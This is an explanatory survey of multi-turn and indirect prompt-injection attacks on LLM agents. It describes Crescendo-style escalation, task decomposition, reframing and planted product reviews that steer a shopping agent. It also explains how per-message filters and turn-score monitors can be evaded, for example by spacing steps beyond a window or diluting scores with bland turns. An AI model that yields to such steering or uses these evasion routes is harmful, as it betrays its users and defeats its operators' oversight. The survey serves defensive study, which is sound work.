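# Gradual Prompt Injection: Steering LLM Agents Through Reframing, Many Turns and Indirect Pressure

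## What gradual steering of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a large language model that calls tools, such as an email account, a file system, a web browser or a payment service, in a loop until it has finished a task. Gradual steering means moving such an agent, over several turns, towards doing something that it would refuse if asked outright or that its user never wanted. No single turn looks forbidden. The steering may come from the agent's own user, or from an outsider who never talks to the agent and only writes text that it will later read, such as a web page, a product description or an email. Research on the subject grew out of work on chatbot jailbreaks and prompt injection, and it uses terms from both, not always consistently.

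### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting. A program passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a calendar search. The program runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model then processes the whole text again and writes either another call or a reply to the user. The US standards body NIST (2025) describes this loop in similar terms in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and notes that hostile text entering on one pass can hijack the actions that follow.

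A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. By the tenth pass, it may hold the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message from the user, every tool call with its result, and the model's own written reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives all this as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Tags mark each stretch as system, user, assistant or tool text, and each role is supposed to carry its own authority. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Ye and colleagues argue that this fails because models identify the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its tag.

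Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. NIST draws the comparison because in both cases data and instructions travel through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees that the two look similar but considers the comparison dangerous as a guide to defence. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's input in a form that the database engine will never execute. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so he doubts that anyone will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

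Gradual steering depends on the agent choosing each action based on all the text so far. A claim that entered the context at the second turn is still there at the ninth, and it affects the ninth action as much as the user's original request does.

### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak gets a model to produce or do something that its safety training should make it refuse. In a direct prompt injection, a user's message overrides the application developer's instructions, for example when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's refund rules. An indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content it reads while working. The standard example is a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's software to recommend him.

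These terms overlap, because "jailbreak" names the rule that gives way and "injection" names the route by which the text gets in. Authors draw the borders in different places:

- NIST calls every attack by the primary user a direct prompting attack. Jailbreaks are one kind of these, and direct prompt injection covers the cases in which the user's instructions join more trusted ones, such as a system prompt.
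- *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) deals only with the indirect kind. The prompt is trustworthy, the data is not, and the attack consists of an instruction placed in the data.
- Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's text impersonates a more privileged role.
- OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from a non-profit foundation, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection".

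The developer Willison (2024) had already objected to the broad usage in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", but it has persisted. The security firm CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* counts bypassed safety controls among the results of prompt injection and catalogues more than 185 direct and indirect techniques. Under this definition, a user who gradually gets a chatbot to bypass its safety controls over ten messages has carried out a prompt injection. OWASP has also changed how it uses the term. According to the trade publication SC Media, the foundation tied it closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and separated direct from indirect techniques more clearly by 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection is again first in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's ranking.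 A ranking or success rate for "prompt injection" therefore means little unless the reader knows who wrote the hostile text and through which channel it arrived.

### Two adversaries

A compact notation for this comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of long attacks on agents. They write a session as a sequence of four-part steps:

$$(p_1, a_1, o_1, r_1),\quad (p_2, a_2, o_2, r_2),\quad \ldots,\quad (p_n, a_n, o_n, r_n)$$

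Here *p* is a prompt from the user, *a* an action by the agent (usually a tool call), *o* the observation that comes back from the environment, and *r* the agent's response to the user. Each action depends on the current prompt and on everything before it. The notation also covers a session in which the user gives one instruction and the agent works alone. The session's trajectory is the full record from first prompt to last response. A turn is one user message or one tool result, and what the agent does about it.

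The attacker wants the agent to carry out a malicious task, *T\**. If the user is the adversary, he replaces some prompts with hostile ones, *p\**. If the environment is the adversary, an outsider replaces some observations with hostile ones, *o\**, by writing on a web page, in a document or in a code comment that the agent will fetch. Under both threat models, the attack succeeds if the agent's actions together accomplish *T\**. No single action has to do so, and most of the session can be legitimate.

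A hostile user attacks an agent that is working for him, so the harm falls on somebody else, perhaps the company that runs the agent. When the environment is hostile, the victim is typically the user. A hostile user reads every reply and can adjust his next message, whereas the owner of a hostile web page usually writes his text once and learns little about its effect. In one of their attacks through tool results, however, Jiang and colleagues let the outside attacker inspect all of the agent's tool calls and intermediate reasoning, and rewrite his text after a failed run. They call access to the agent's reasoning a "white-box" setting, but NIST reserves that term for full knowledge of a system, including the model's weights.

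### Reframing, decomposition and semantic pressure

In one of the benchmark's demonstrations, a shopping agent with a standing instruction to keep costs down is asked to find a quick-drying men's T-shirt in a given size and colour for less than $70. Without an attack, the agent finds shirts priced from $13.71 to $59.99 and buys the cheapest. Jiang and colleagues then add three snippets to the search results and four to a product page, all favouring premium shirts and including a claim that they last three times as long. In this run the agent buys a shirt at $49.99, about 3.6 times the lowest price shown. Its "frugality score" drops from 1.0 to 0.22, which is consistent with a scale from 0 for the highest price shown to 1 for the lowest.

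This is a single pair of runs, picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the trick works. It does show that an attack of this sort need not look much like an attack. The purchase stays below the $70 limit, and no safety policy forbids buying an expensive T-shirt. The result is wrong only because the agent didn't follow its instructions.

The claim about durability is an example of semantic pressure, which is influence through claims, reasons, authority or preferences in the text, without an explicit command. An honest reviewer might have written the same sentence, and a shopping agent that ignored all reviews would be of little use. Under the narrow definition in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, the sentence is not an injection because it contains no instruction. Jiang and colleagues' strategies for semantic pressure also include direct overrides that explicitly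 contradict the cost rule, so their success rates for it cover both persuasion and commands.

Reframing changes the stated purpose, role or situation to make the same request appear legitimate. Several of the benchmark's other strategies do this with text that poses as an update to the user's preferences, appeals to a company's purchasing policy, or redefines the task as a search for quality. If the agent thinks its job is to find a shirt that lasts, a $49.99 shirt may well be the right choice.

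A user can also reframe. If an employer has set the lowest-price rule, an employee who wants a particular brand might tell the agent that the shirt is for a client event, where cheap clothes would embarrass the firm.

Or he might leave the rule alone and use decomposition, which splits a forbidden task into steps that are each allowed. He first asks for a comparison of fabrics, then for the makers with the best durability ratings, then for a shortlist from the top maker only. Finally, he asks for the cheapest shirt on the shortlist, which is almost word for word the employer's rule, and the employee still gets his brand.

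An attacker can combine all of these. Reframing or pressure can fit into one well-placed paragraph, but it becomes gradual when the attacker spreads it out. In the shopping demonstration, each snippet looks harmless by itself, and the earlier ones are already in the agent's context when it reads the next.

### Origins

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants prompts in material that an application is likely to retrieve. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing chat (which ran on GPT-4), code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose. Text on a web page that was invisible to human visitors could influence the assistant in the browser's sidebar when it read the page.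 They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing a fetched page resembles running untrusted code.

Some of their variants already spread an attack over time. A small injection could make the model fetch a larger one from elsewhere, and an injection that copied itself into an application's memory could return in a later session. They also described an outsider tricking the user into pasting hostile text into the chat. This case falls between the two threat models because the text arrives as a prompt, *p*, but the user did not write it and is the victim.

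A year later, three researchers at Microsoft presented the best-known form of the gradual conversation, a jailbreak called Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). The attacker opens with an innocuous, rather abstract question related to the real goal. In each later message, the attacker refers to something in the model's previous reply and asks for a little more of it. In the paper's schematic example, the attacker gets the model to write an article of misinformation without ever stating the false claims. The model supplies them when it answers a neutral question about what worried people might say, and the attacker then only asks it to rearrange and sharpen its own words.

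Russinovich and colleagues attribute the effect to language models' tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. The comparison describes how the attack proceeds, but it does not establish that anything similar happens inside the model. When the model refused during their manual tests, the researchers usually used the chat interface to edit the question and resend it, which removed the refusal from the conversation.

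In a Crescendo attack, the attacker gradually steers a model into writing the text they want. Jiang and colleagues apply the same approach to agents, where the last step is a tool call with consequences outside the chat.

### How researchers score attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. It depends on how many attempts or turns the attacker is allowed. Russinovich and colleagues allowed up to four attempts per task in their manual tests, and Jiang and colleagues set limits of 5 to 20 turns, depending on the type of attack. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran an automated version of Crescendo on 200 harmful objectives and report 149 successes, or 74.5%. The other 51 runs stopped because the attacking model's prompt exceeded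 a length limit. Excluding those runs, the rate would be 100%.

A detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are attacks, and it falls quickly when attacks are rare. For example, if 100 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 attacks and 999 harmless sessions, so its precision is about 8%.

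Many detectors give each session a score and let the operator choose the threshold for an alarm. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless sessions without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector's AUROC depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The detector that Sheta and colleagues examined had an AUROC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from another language model and 0.76 when they came from real users. At a threshold chosen on the artificial conversations, it flagged more than 90% of the harmless conversations from real users.

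## Why a filter that reads one message can miss a gradual attack

A single-request filter scores one message or tool result at a time and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most language-model services rely on defences that judge only the current request.

An accountant might write "Send the file to the address I gave you earlier" after asking an agent to prepare a client's invoice. A thief might write the same message after getting the agent, over several innocent-sounding turns, to collect a company's customer records in one file. A filter that reads only this message gives it the same score in both cases, so any threshold that blocks the thief also blocks the accountant. A better classifier doesn't help, because the difference lies in earlier turns that the filter never receives.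 If every message in an attack also appears in harmless sessions, the whole attack gets past any such filter that doesn't block ordinary users.

### The argument as a theorem

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *Reflections and Fragments*. They model a conversation as a game in which a defender either answers or refuses each prompt. One test checks each prompt and its reply for harm, and another checks the finished conversation. In a mosaic attack, every pair passes the first test but the conversation fails the second. A prompt is an "ambiguous fragment" if answering it would complete the harm after one series of earlier prompts but help an honest user after another.

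Suppose a defender who reads only the current prompt answers such a fragment with probability *p*. The earlier prompts can't affect *p*, so the attack succeeds with the same probability that the honest user gets his answer. To prevent every attack, the defender has to set *p* to zero, and then the honest user never gets an answer. Reading the last ten messages doesn't solve this in general, because the message that distinguishes the two users may be eleven turns back.

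The theorem matters only if ambiguous fragments exist. To check roughly how many harmful goals can be split up, La Malfa and colleagues had a language model break about 40,000 harmful objectives into parts. A second model judged that the parts still carried the original intent in 38.8% of cases. That figure depends on the judgement of both models and does not measure how often the same parts occur in ordinary traffic.

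The theorem also assumes that no single reply is harmful in itself, so it doesn't cover some gradual attacks. For example, a Crescendo conversation may end with a complete misinformation article, which a filter that reads single replies could catch. But an agent that makes a series of permitted tool calls may never produce a reply that is harmful in itself.

No operator expects zero failures from a filter, and Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, give a version that allows for mistakes. It uses the total variation distance between attack messages and harmless ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of messages. The messages that a filter flags form one such set, so

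$$\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\text{attack messages},\ \text{harmless messages})$$

If the distance is 0.05 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of messages, the filter can catch at most 6% of the attack messages, no matter how capable the classifier is.

Splitting an attack into pieces does not by itself make this distance small. Hu and Wang tested the trained detector that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that they had only cut up. When they also made each piece look like ordinary tool output, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance. Joining the pieces into one text before scoring also gave about 0.50, so a detector can be given the whole attack and still miss it. A monitor that scored whether the pieces could fit together into a single object reached 1.00. Hu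 and Wang worked mainly with program code hidden in three pieces within one session, so their figures don't carry over to slow persuasion.

A filter can also fail because it has less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work, even when a single prompt contains the complete attack. The attacker hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic construction that is quick to make but slow to solve, and encodes the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't because it has to run much faster than the model.

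The proof requires a model that looks for such puzzles and obeys them, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. The result also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. The thief who writes "the address I gave you earlier" needs no cryptography, because the filter doesn't have the earlier turns and more computing time would not supply them.

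### Combining scores across turns

The natural remedy is to score every turn and combine the scores, but a plain sum mostly measures how long the session is. In an example with invented scores, an attacker leads an agent through six turns that score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. A threshold of 0.50 on single turns misses all of them. The six scores add up to 1.80, but a harmless session of twenty turns at 0.10 each adds up to 2.00.

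If harmless turns average 0.10, the operator can subtract 0.10 from every turn before adding them up. The attack then totals 1.20 and the harmless session totals 0.

A more patient attacker might use only two turns at 0.45 in a twenty-turn session and keep the other eighteen at 0.10. The mean is then 0.135, hardly above that of a harmless session, so averaging hides the attack. The corrected sum is 0.70.

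Real users are less uniform than this, so the corrected sum may not work as well as it has so far. Suppose a novelist asks about poisons in one turn out of ten. That turn scores 0.60, and the other nine score 0.10 each. A security engineer, whose work involves passwords and break-ins, has forty turns that score 0.12 each. The table also includes a sliding window, which adds the corrected scores of three consecutive turns and keeps the highest total. The patient attacker's two suspicious turns are ten turns apart, so no window contains both.

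| Rule | Six-turn attack | Patient attack (20 turns) | Harmless (20 turns) | Novelist (10 turns) | Engineer (40 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Sum | 1.80 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 4.80 |
| Corrected sum | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Three-turn window | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

No row has a threshold that flags both attacks without flagging any of the three harmless sessions. The maximum is equivalent to the single-request filter, so it fails against any attack that stays below the level honest users occasionally reach.

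Averaging the scores of all turns fails when the attacker surrounds a few suspicious turns with many harmless ones. The average also doesn't rise when the same level of suspicion persists. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average of equal scores is always that same score, whether there is one turn or twenty, so a session in which every turn scores 0.5 can never reach a threshold of 0.7.

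Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds a bonus for the share of turns that match a suspicious text pattern, and another for the variety of patterns. Four turns that each score 0.5 and match the same pattern get a combined score of 0.95, and the rule blocks them. Three clean turns and one at 0.3 get 0.41 and pass. On a test set of 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the rule caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. But nearly all the attacks were artificial, because Corll had assembled them from phrases in a collection of single-turn jailbreaks. The share of matching turns is also a kind of average, so harmless turns lower it. Of the 54 attacks that the rule missed, 15 were escalating conversations whose harmless opening turns had this effect.

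A plain sum fails against a short attack because the operator has to set the threshold above the total of a long harmless session. Subtracting the benign average from each turn's score fixes this, but turns that score below the average then help the attacker by lowering the total. Fourteen bland turns at 0.05 would cancel the patient attacker's 0.70. CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes in a series of measurements, reduces this effect by never letting the running total fall below zero. Bland turns at the start of the session then no longer help the attacker, but bland turns between two suspicious ones still do.

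The engineer's session shows another weakness of the corrected sum. Harmless users differ from one another, and small differences add up over a long session. The engineer's numbers are invented, but the same problem appears with measured scores. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summed scores read from inside one model. When they corrected the sum only by removing the benign average, 20% of harmless sessions still raised false alarms.

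A sliding window ignores old turns, so long harmless sessions no longer build up a high total. But an attacker can evade it by spacing the steps further apart than the window is long. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to argue for its own detector, a neural network that learns what to carry forward from each turn.

### What a memory has to hold

A learned memory can vary its calculation from session to session. For example, it can learn to give a question about backups more weight when it comes after a question about passwords than when it comes before one. La Malfa and colleagues study the ideal case, a compact record they call a watchman, which is updated at every turn and lets the defender tell whether answering the current prompt could lead to harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, a defender with an exact record can avoid every failure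 and still help honest users.

If the harm depends on which of *m* pieces the attacker already has, an exact record may need to distinguish 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. For 20 pieces, that is 1,048,576 states, but storing the current one takes only 20 bits, so storage isn't the difficulty.

Knowing which combinations are harmful can be much harder. If the defender has stored *N* items and can only query a black box to learn whether a given combination completes the harm, an exact check may take 2<sup>*N*</sup> queries. This worst case assumes that harm follows no pattern. If adding an item never makes a harmful combination harmless, one query on the full set is enough. Many real cases are probably closer to this, since an attacker who has the customer records and a way to send them is no less dangerous after making an unrelated request.

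Small error rates matter more over a long session. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the record wrongly marks an unsafe turn as safe at a rate of at most 1%, the chance of failure over 20 turns can be as high as 20%. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) includes a similar calculation for agents whose safety checks start afresh at each step. If every step carries at least a 1% chance of compromise and the agent never stops, the chance of a compromise within 100 steps is at least 63%.

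A learned memory may handle nearly every session in a test set correctly and still fail on some rare sequence of turns. An attacker can deliberately search for such a sequence and then use it every time. The memory is most likely to fail on an attack unlike anything in its training data.

La Malfa and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders against each other in multi-turn conversations. On jailbreak objectives they had not used in training, the defender built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reduced attack success from 15.4% to 7.3%. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%, so part of the gain may come from refusing more often in general.

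A filter can also use hand-written rules to keep track of earlier turns. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes forbidden patterns over a whole conversation and compiles each into a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state as turns arrive. A match stays on record however long the session lasts, and an operator can inspect the turns that caused it. The filter does not detect attacks that fit none of the patterns.

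### Pressure without a command

Combining scores helps only if at least some turns in an attack score higher than harmless ones. Semantic pressure can remove that difference. A detector trained to find commands would find none in the durability claim in Jiang and colleagues' shopping demonstration. If each of the demonstration's seven snippets scores the same as an ordinary product review, the corrected sum stays at zero no matter how many similar snippets are added.

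Corll also tested the scoring rule on two sets of attacks written in innocuous language, one Crescendo-style and one using social engineering. Recall was 0% on both, and Corll excluded them from the main results, considering them beyond what text patterns can detect. These attacks targeted chat models, and a trained classifier might do better than a list of patterns. Hu and Wang found a comparable gap with a monitor trained to recognize harmless assembled output. Its AUROC was 0.956 when the hidden payload was program code but 0.406, below chance, when the payload was a harmful instruction in plain language.

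A detector for semantic pressure has to compare the agent's next action with what the user asked for. If the user said to keep costs down, buying the $49.99 shirt is wrong no matter who wrote the reviews. A filter that reads one message can't make this comparison, because the instruction is in the first turn and the purchase is in the last. The instruction also has to be clear enough to tell whether the agent broke it. If the user had asked for "a good shirt", the same snippets might count as useful advice.

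### Identical transcripts

Suppose two sales managers each ask an agent to export the customer list, sort it by revenue and save it to a personal drive. One wants to work on a long flight, and the other is about to join a competitor. Their messages and the agent's tool calls are identical, so even a detector with a perfect memory of both sessions has no basis for treating them differently. Hu and Wang's inequality holds for whole trajectories as well as single messages. When attack and harmless trajectories have the same distribution, the distance in the inequality is zero and recall can't exceed the false-alarm rate.

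La Malfa and colleagues' positive result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any answer an honest user needs cannot lead to harm in anyone else's hands. The sales manager example violates that assumption, so no filter can both protect the company and serve the honest manager.

Sun and colleagues study attackers who divide a task among several accounts and combine the answers elsewhere. The service receives the same requests whether one person collects all the answers or several unrelated people collect one each. They prove that nothing computed from the requests alone, including text embeddings, classifier scores and the model's internal activations, can distinguish the two situations. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about monitoring agents' messages. Even with the exact probability of every message, a monitor can't determine which private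 state of the sender produced a given message.

Sun and colleagues also calculate what protection costs in this situation. If the attacker gets one attempt and his requests are indistinguishable from harmless requests for the same pieces, the lowest attack success rate that any defence can achieve is

$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

Here *B* is the expected number of harmless requests that the defence blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In one of the test sets, 91 forbidden programming tasks are split into 365 pieces, with one harmless request for each piece. Stopping every attack means blocking at least one piece per task, and therefore 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or about 25%. By the same formula, a defence that blocks only 1% of harmless requests would still let about 96% of the attacks through.

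This result depends on the attacker's accounts looking like everyone else's. If honest users have accounts that the service recognises and the attacker uses new ones, the service can treat newcomers more strictly and stop most attacks with little downside. The advantage disappears once the attacker can retry. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that monitoring requests across many users helps, but that decomposition can often still defeat it.

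In cases like these, text alone can't show whether a request is legitimate before the agent acts, but other evidence can. The company could check whether the manager has permission to export the list, or whether he has handed in his notice. It could also forbid all exports to personal drives, so that it doesn't have to judge his intentions, though this would somewhat inconvenience an honest manager.

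Identical transcripts are less of an obstacle to detection when the attacker is an outsider who writes something the agent reads, such as a product review. No detector can tell from the review alone whether its writer was honest or paid, but it can check the agent's purchase against the user's instructions. If the user is the attacker, he writes those instructions himself, so the detector has nothing to check the purchase against unless an employer or the operator has set rules.

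Nobody has established how often such cases arise in practice. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks split across separate sessions, notes that an estimate would require private usage logs that its researchers did not have.

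## Experiments on chat models: gradual conversations against single requests

Testers usually measure a language model's safety with single hostile prompts, each sent in a new chat. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared this method with attacks in longer conversations, using 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks in conversations succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time.

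### Cisco's 15 models

Conley and Chang tested the bare models, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product adds. These are their results for ten of the models:

| Model | Single requests | Conversations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
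| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other five, three Claude models and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, had rates of 12% to 14% in conversations. SC Media, which gives the single-request figure for Claude Opus 4.6, notes that Amazon's three Nova models were the only ones weaker against single requests than against conversations. GPT-5.4 did much better than Nova 2 Lite against single requests but worse in conversations. If each model faced an equal share of the attacks, about 466, a rate of 12% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points, so the order of the six models between 11% and 14% is uncertain.

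The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its rate in conversations fell from 88.30% with reasoning off to 43.47% with it on. Conley and Chang changed nothing else, so this is the best-controlled comparison in the study.

The Nova results show that the two tests differ in more than length, since conversations scored 34 points lower than single prompts on Nova Micro. An attacker who may send several messages can begin with the best single prompt and stop if it works, so with the same prompts available, a conversation can't succeed less often than a single request. But Conley and Chang's single prompts include disguised text and impersonation templates, while their conversations use role-play, reframed refusals and tasks split into parts, and the report doesn't match the two sets goal by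 goal. It also counts attacks rather than conversations, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so a conversation with one success and four failures lowers the rate. If such differences can produce the gap on Nova Micro, they may also account for part of the rise on Gemini 3 Pro.

Crescendo, the most gradual of the five strategies, had the lowest average success rate, at 20.04%. In it, the attacker builds on the model's own replies in small steps. Role-play had the highest rate, at 29.89%, and an attacker can set up a role in his first message. Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least exposed models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

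SC Media quotes Cisco's conclusion that protection has to move outside the model, into guardrails and monitoring. Cisco has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells guardrails, and Cisco (2026) lists developing and deploying such protections among its AI team's tasks. Its researchers also chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and Conley and Chang reused the existing success labels without rechecking them. Their figures are useful for comparing models under one demanding test, but not for estimating how often attackers succeed in practice.

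An earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a similar result. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*. Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models* puts the highest success rate at 92.78%.

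### Asking a medical question again

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) avoids some of these problems by keeping the goal fixed throughout each conversation. It uses 466 questions that patients might ask a chatbot and that are easy to answer unsafely, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. Each question opens a four-turn conversation. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then plays a patient who doesn't accept a refusal. It reads the whole conversation and chooses its own tactics, such as claiming an emergency or medical training. GPT-4o-mini also grades each reply from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counts as unsafe.

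In two milder versions, the patient applies urgency, false authority and emotional pressure in a fixed order, using either prepared messages or messages reworded to fit the last reply. The table gives the share of unsafe replies at each turn.

| Model and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, prepared messages | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded messages | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
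| GPT-4.1-mini, free choice of tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, free choice of tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies at statistically indistinguishable rates at the first turn, but by the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini gave them 19 times as often. Sheoran and Hao ran these general-purpose models as medical assistants without a system prompt, so a hospital's own product might behave differently.

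Each percentage covers the replies at one turn only, so it doesn't rise just because the patient has had more attempts. Something in the conversation changed how GPT-4.1-mini answered. The change was hardly gradual, since 43 of the 44 points came with the second message. According to Sheoran and Hao, about half of those second messages only restated the question. Some kinds of question also had more room to get worse because they started with fewer unsafe replies. Unsafe replies about health misinformation rose from 15.0% to 83.8%, while those to requests for a diagnosis rose from 69.7% to 84.8%.

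Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have treated persistence as a warning sign. It explicitly described the patient's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies. However, its final unsafe reply rate of 4.1% makes it look safer than it was, because it answered the first question unsafely in 31.8% of the conversations. Many jailbreak studies count an unsafe reply at any turn, and by that measure Claude's rate would be at least 31.8%.

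A better attacker might also have drawn out more unsafe replies. When Sheoran and Hao had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the patient against itself, 49.4% of the second replies were unsafe, compared with 28.3% against GPT-4o-mini. The later turns of that experiment are unusable because the attacking Claude refused to write 54% of the fourth messages, and the software passed its refusals on as if the patient had written them. The grading has weaknesses too, since the judge read only the latest message and reply, and in the main experiment the judge and the attacker were the same model.

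### Conversations written in advance

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The attacker's messages stay the same whatever the model replies. For comparison, a separate program wrote single prompts for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often on the first attempt, and their lead grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8 points.

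The comparison favoured these scripts because Song and colleagues had already tested candidates on a panel of models and kept those that succeeded often. The single prompts came from a different generator, so the gap partly reflects how good each generator is. Picking the categories where single prompts did worst also favours the conversations, because an unusually low score is likely to rise on a second test.

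Early evidence that conversations succeed more often than single requests came from human testers. In 2024, Li and colleagues published MHJ, a collection of 537 jailbreak conversations by human testers, ranging from 2 to 34 turns. *M2S* (2025) recounts that human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, against defences that kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%. The attacks differed in whether people or programs produced them as well as in the number of turns, and a skilled human might also have written better single prompts.

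Many of the MHJ conversations still worked on a model released in 2025. When Song and colleagues replayed them to GPT-4.1-mini, 40.2% succeeded on the first attempt according to one automated judge and 70.1% according to another.

### Gradualness or more attempts?

An attacker who sends five messages gets five replies, and any one of them may contain what he wants. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for single requests, and credits the difference to gradual steering and to feedback from earlier replies. But if a single request succeeds 35% of the time, five independent requests would succeed at least once with probability

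$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 0.88$$

Five separate requests would reach 88% if they were independent, slightly more than the conversations achieved. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, so five would probably reach less than 88%. The conversations may therefore still have helped, but the two published percentages are not enough to establish this.

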